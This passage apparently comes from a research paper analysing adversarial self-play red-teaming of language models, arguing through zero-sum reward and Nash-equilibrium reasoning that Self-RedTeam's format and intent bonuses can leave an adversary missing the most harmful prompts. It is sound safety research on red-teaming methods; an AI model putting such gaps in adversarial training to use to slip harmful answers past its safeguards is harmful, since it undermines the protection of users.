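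In the zero-sum version of the language game, suppose that harmful answers have negative reward and a refusal always has zero reward. Then no prompt can produce a negative average reward at a Nash equilibrium. If one did, the adversary would use it, and the protagonist could do better by refusing everything.

By the same argument, the adversary's training matters. If the protagonist responds as well as possible to an adversary that is within δ of its best response, some prompts may still have an average reward as low as −δ. When rewards range from −1 to 1, a δ of 0.5 leaves room for seriously harmful answers.

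Self-RedTeam's rewards do not quite fit this argument because bonuses keep them from adding up to zero. Both roles earn a bonus for using the required answer format, and the adversary earns another for preserving the request's intent. The adversary may earn more from a prompt that is easier to write correctly than from one that does more damage, so even an adversary trained to its optimum under these rewards could miss the worst prompt.
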